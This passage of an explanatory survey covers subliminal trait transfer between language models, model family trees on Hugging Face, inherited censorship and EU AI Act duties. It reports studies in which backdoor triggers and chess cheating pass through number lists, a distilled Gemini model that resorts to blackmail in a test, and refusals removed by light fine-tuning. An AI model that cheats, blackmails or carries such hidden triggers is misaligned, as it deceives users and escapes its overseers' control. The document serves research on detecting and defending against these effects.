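*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies a similar digit classifier and attributes the transfer to student updates that stay aligned with the trait over many steps. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a version of the result for the digit task itself. In their analysis, the never-negative part remains during longer training, but terms from the teacher's training on other examples can add to it or subtract from it. They also explain that random noise transfers more than real images do because it exercises more of the network.

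The outputs that the student imitates have to reflect the trait, or Jd will be too small to matter. In another of Zhang and Chen's tests, the teacher recognised digits correctly but had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. The student imitated only the teacher's answers about digits. A small, simple network picked up the confusion at 41% of the teacher's rate, and a simulated quantum network at 95%. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, hardly picked it up at all.

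In most of the language-model experiments, the teacher differs from the student only in its instructions, so the two start with the same weights. Blank and colleagues propose that the trait passes through a shift in the model's internal activations. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts these activations in a roughly constant direction, and that fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. For four of 16 animals, adding the corresponding direction to the original model didn't change its stated preference, and those four preferences didn't pass to students.

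Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such a shift only when they created the teacher's preference by adding a direction to its activations. When the teacher's preference came from written instructions, students acquired it without the shift. The two papers used mostly different models and calculated the direction differently, so it isn't clear which account applies more widely.

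### Why paraphrasing destroys the signal

Earlier researchers had found that paraphrasing the teacher's text or shuffling its numbers removes the effect. Hadley and Gultepe think this is because the link between an animal and particular numbers is an accident of the model's weights. Such a link depends on the exact tokens, which a paraphrase changes even if it keeps the meaning. A paraphrase could preserve a link based on meaning, such as a cat lover might show by writing more nines because cats have nine lives.

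To test whether the link depends on meaning, researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. If the link depended on meaning, the noise should have weakened it.

However, meaning does seem to play some part. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers 30 favourite colours, cities or animals and measured how much each student's preference for every option rose. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of them a closely related trait did. Related colours also tended to shift the teacher's numbers in similar ways, which purely accidental links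 would not explain. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss much of what the student learned.

Shuffling isn't a dependable defence either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number had come first in a list. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Blank and colleagues found that paraphrasing can even introduce a trait if the paraphrasing model has it.

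Someone with the right tools may be able to detect a trait in the teacher's output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's instructions from that output, even when training a student on it doesn't pass on the trait.

### Adapters and fragile results

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) questioned how much the effect matters in practice. In their tests, it disappeared when they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and it depended heavily on the student's standing instructions. One student trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With instructions that called it Qwen, the rate was 0.9%.

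Nief and colleagues also found that medium-sized adapters passed on hidden traits most strongly. Feng and colleagues corrected this finding by using the step size that gave the strongest effect for each adapter. The effect then fell steadily as the adapter's size, r, rose from 1 to 256. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. These figures are close to a worst case because of how the step sizes were chosen.

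Full fine-tuning can also pass on the preference. Feng and colleagues found that it needs far more data to do so, and Tang and colleagues observed the effect with full fine-tuning in a model of 160 million weights. Penalties that keep the student near its starting weights also made the effect stronger, even though limiting how far a model's weights can change often helps preserve its refusals. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simple way to fit the teacher's numbers.

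### Does the student need the same base?

Tang and colleagues separated the effects of several things that two models can share, using Pythia models of the same size that were all pre-trained on the same collection of text. The table shows how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and how much the preference typically rose in those students.

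| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-trained weights | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the text, but not the random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Hidden traits can pass between models that don't share a base, but the effect is usually small. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

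Other experiments found no advantage for a shared base. In all eight settings tested in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student from a separately trained Pythia model acquired the trait at least as strongly as one that shared the teacher's base. The paper's explanation is that models trained on similar text arrange their tokens in similar ways.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Those probabilities included the ones for animal names, though. In a version limited to the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the names stopped almost all transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Some transfer between different models therefore depends on the probabilities of words that name the trait, even if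 those words never appear in the text.

### Skills, images and a judge's scores

Dubiński and colleagues showed that backdoors, not just simple preferences, can pass this way to a model whose starting weights were clean. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name, then trained a student on lists of numbers the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of requests with women's names and on none with men's names.

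Another teacher was good at counting letters. Training a student on its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a third test, the student had to win at chess against an opponent it could beat only by cheating. Training on number lists from a teacher that cheated raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%. The chess student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, which gave it more information than most developers would use.

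The effect can also cross from text to pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only number lists to train student copies of a model that handles both. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's favourite thing. The researchers then used the students to interpret requests for an image generator. When the student's teacher favoured cats, the request "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Teachers' favourite colours and art styles hardly affected the pictures.

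Sometimes a student model picks up the topic of its teacher's trait but not the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The teacher's attitude mattered much more when the topic was the colour crimson.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) went further and gave the student no text from another model. The student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, a judge model with a favourite animal scored them, and training rewarded the highest-scoring lists. Kim and Choi found that the student picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, and in several of those settings the student's actual choice of animal didn't change. They detected no transfer when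 the judge came from a different model family.

### Traits from the model that wrote the answers

Developers often fine-tune a model on ordinary answers written by another model, and these answers can pass on traits even when the two models don't share a base model. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced two faults in Gemini 3 Flash to such answers. The model doubted that the year was 2026, and it tended to resort to blackmail in a contrived test.

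The researchers took 10,000 requests from OLMo's training data and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on different sets of answers to them. Both faults appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not with OLMo's original answers, which came from two other models, or with answers from the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. A third trait, the model's expression of negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended more on the requests than on who had answered them.

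Removing the suspicious examples, about 7% of requests whose answers mentioned a date, barely reduced the date confusion. Replacing Gemini's answers to those requests with OLMo's eliminated it. The same was true for blackmail with the 5% of requests that involved role-play. It seems that the model still learned these behaviors from the remaining Gemini answers unless the training data showed it a different way to respond.

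Google DeepMind counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The students also differed from their teacher, showing less date confusion and more blackmail. The student may instead infer what kind of assistant would write such answers and adopt that assistant's other habits. Later results from Tang and colleagues weaken the argument about different weights, but ordinary answers contain enough meaning to explain the transfer without hidden patterns like those in number data. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which filtered answers to everyday requests passed on a preference for the United Kingdom. Such data can affect models from other families, and later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the text. Shang and colleagues deliberately used distillation to pass on refusals,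 and this also worked across different models.

A July 2026 test by the company CTGT found that a student model did not pick up its teacher's censorship. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, to teach finance tasks to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the test used 152 pairs of questions, each matching one about China with a similar one that didn't mention it, and that models from four companies judged the answers. CTGT's summary on Hacker News, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* (posted by cgorlla), reports that the teacher's answers to sensitive questions were far from what was expected, while the student behaved like its American base model.

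This is weak evidence that distillation from a censored model is safe. CTGT promotes its own distilled models, and it tested only one trait, using financial training data where the teacher had little reason to censor anything. The student also had a different base, so little transfer would be expected anyway from the research on number lists. A student built on DeepSeek's own base and trained on the same finance answers would have been a much harder test.

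## How far can one base model's faults spread, and who must answer for them?

A fault in a popular base model can reach thousands of derived models, because developers adapt the published weights and others then adapt the results. Public records show which models are related, but not which of them still have the fault. In the European Union, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely takes on the original provider's legal duties.

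### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relationships on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, using the listed details of all 1.86 million models there. Anyone who uploads a derived model can tag it with the name of its base and the way they adapted it, whether by fine-tuning, training an adapter, merging several models, or quantizing the weights (storing each number less precisely to save memory). Following these tags from model to model gives a family tree.

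The family tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 models in five generations. Developers had made 18 models directly from the base, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by quantizing. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants. In many families, most models are made directly from the base, but some chains are nearly 40 generations long.

To measure how closely relatives resemble each other, Laufer and colleagues turned each model's listed details into a list of numbers, one for each term. The number is how often the term appears, divided by the share of all models that have it, so rare terms count more. For two such lists v and w, the similarity is

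v·w / (‖v‖‖w‖),

which is 1 for identical descriptions and 0 for descriptions with no terms in common.

Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and similarity generally fell with distance in the family tree. But two models fine-tuned from the same base resembled each other more than either resembled the base. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the descriptions tend to change in the same direction each time a model is fine-tuned. Some of this may be because fine-tuning software often writes a standard description automatically.

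About 15% of derived models had a different licence from their base, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma licence restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When developers replaced this licence, they mostly chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Some of these changes may breach the original licence, and a company that reads only the derived model's licence could miss a restriction that still applies.

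Derived models also had shorter model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model's uses, limits and risks. On average, a derived model's card was about half as long as its base model's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Derived models listed fewer languages, often just English.

These findings are based on how models are described rather than how they behave. A model listed as English-only may still translate French, and a family tree can't show whether a base model's biases persisted or its refusals weakened. The trees also omit relationships that nobody declared, and they treat different sizes of one model, such as two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, as separate families.

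### How concentrated is reuse?

More derived models now start from Qwen than from any other developer's models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's and was growing by 180 to 210 models a day. The Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

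The number of models derived from Qwen depends heavily on what counts as derived. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000.

Any of these numbers would overstate how far a single fault spreads. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so the derived models don't all start from the same weights. Most models on the site also have few users. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. But the counts exclude every model that a company adapts privately.

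### Why separate products could fail the same people

If several companies build products on the same base model, those products may all fail the same people. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this "outcome homogenization". They measured it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently.

Suppose three employers' screening tools each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one qualified applicant in 1,000. If they make the same mistakes, all three reject one in 10, which is 100 times as many. Each tool has the same error rate in both cases, so an employer that tests only its own tool won't notice the difference.

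Bommasani and colleagues found that systems consistently failed the same people more often when they were trained on the same data. Sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended a lot on how the researchers adapted it.

Systems already on the market tend to fail the same people. In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that some people got a wrong result from every system available. Improvements to one system mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

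Shared failures don't prove that products share a base model, because different developers train on much of the same web text and some cases are hard for every model. To isolate the effect of the base, researchers would need to build one set of products from a single base and another from several bases, all for the same task, and compare how often the products in each set fail the same people.

### Does state censorship carry over?

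Censorship in Chinese models is a good test of inheritance because it concerns specific topics that most other models discuss freely. This censorship also matters outside China. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American developers released from January to July 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones.

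How well censorship survives when a model is reused should depend on where it comes from. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) names three possible sources of DeepSeek's censorship: the training text, fine-tuning to follow a policy, and filters added afterwards. A filter on DeepSeek's own website doesn't come with the weights. Refusals learned in fine-tuning might weaken when a developer trains the model on something else, as other refusals often do. If the pre-training text left out or distorted an event, the gap or distortion would probably last longer.

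In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 prompts on sensitive subjects that DeepSeek's R1 model censored but other models did not. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that the censorship persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from R1. This suggests that the censorship comes at least partly from R1's training, not only from a filter on the online service.

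The distilled models, which DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama, inherited R1's censorship through its outputs, not its weights. CTGT's distillation may have passed on no censorship because it covered only finance. The R1 answers DeepSeek used for training also covered writing and factual questions, which gave R1 more opportunities to answer evasively.

Not every Chinese model has R1's censorship to pass on. When Naseh and colleagues gave the same prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, it clearly refused only 13, mostly about the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square. But that count leaves out soft censorship, in which a model evades or deflects a question without refusing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which uses that term, found both this and outright refusals when it tested how models answer questions about Taiwan. Naseh and colleagues also used prompts that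 R1 had censored, so they could have missed subjects that only QwQ avoids.

Developers can remove censorship deliberately. In 2025, the search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on about 40,000 prompts related to censored topics and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the new model answered questions on these topics and still reasoned as well as the original, though it was testing its own product.

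None of these tests covers a more typical case, in which a company fine-tunes a Chinese model on its own non-political documents. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, and score evasive and one-sided answers as well as refusals.

### What developers can find out about a base model

A developer who downloads a base model can inspect its weights and test its behaviour, but usually can't check what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. 凤凰网 reports that about half of the leading models on Hugging Face come with no information about the hardware used to train them.

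Mozilla mentions an exception, a Swiss national model whose developers released the weights, data and training code. With a model like this, researchers can check whether a stereotype matches patterns in the training text, as Yahia and colleagues did.

Maps of model families help identify where else a known fault might appear. Laufer and colleagues cite two earlier maps, one by Horwitz and colleagues covering 1.1 million models and a smaller one called HuggingGraph. If someone finds a backdoor in a base model, they can use such a map to list the derived models to test, though the list will omit any model whose developer didn't name its base.

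Comparing weights can fill some of these gaps. Fine-tuned models usually stay close to their base, so two models with very similar weights probably have a common origin, however their developers describe them. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues published statistical tests for whether two language models were trained independently. But these tests require the weights of both models, which rules out products that run only on a company's servers. Comparing weights also won't reveal distillation.

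### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. They came out on 18 July, two weeks before those duties began to apply. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model and comply with EU copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to safety or fundamental rights.

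A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

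In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes modifications above the threshold as exceptional and limits the new provider's duties to the modification itself. The threshold applies only to outside companies. If the original provider fine-tunes its own model, it legally remains the same model, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025).

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needed about 7 × 10²³ operations. A company would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens to use a third as many. If Meta had kept its figures secret and nobody could estimate them, the fixed threshold would apply, and the company would reach it after about 700 billion tokens.

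Guo and colleagues removed most of a similar model's refusals with just 100 harmless examples. The amount of computing a company uses to modify a model is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

Below the threshold, the original provider keeps the duties for the model, and the company that builds it into a product is responsible for the resulting AI system. The trade site PPC Land notes an exception for original providers that explicitly exclude the EU market. Above the threshold, both companies may have to comply with the rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

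Suppose a recruitment tool inherits a bias against women from an open-source base model that doesn't count as a systemic risk. The AI Act exempts the base model's provider from most documentation duties, but the provider must still publish a summary of the training content. That summary is unlikely to show how the model will evaluate job applications, so the tool's developer has to do its own testing for bias.
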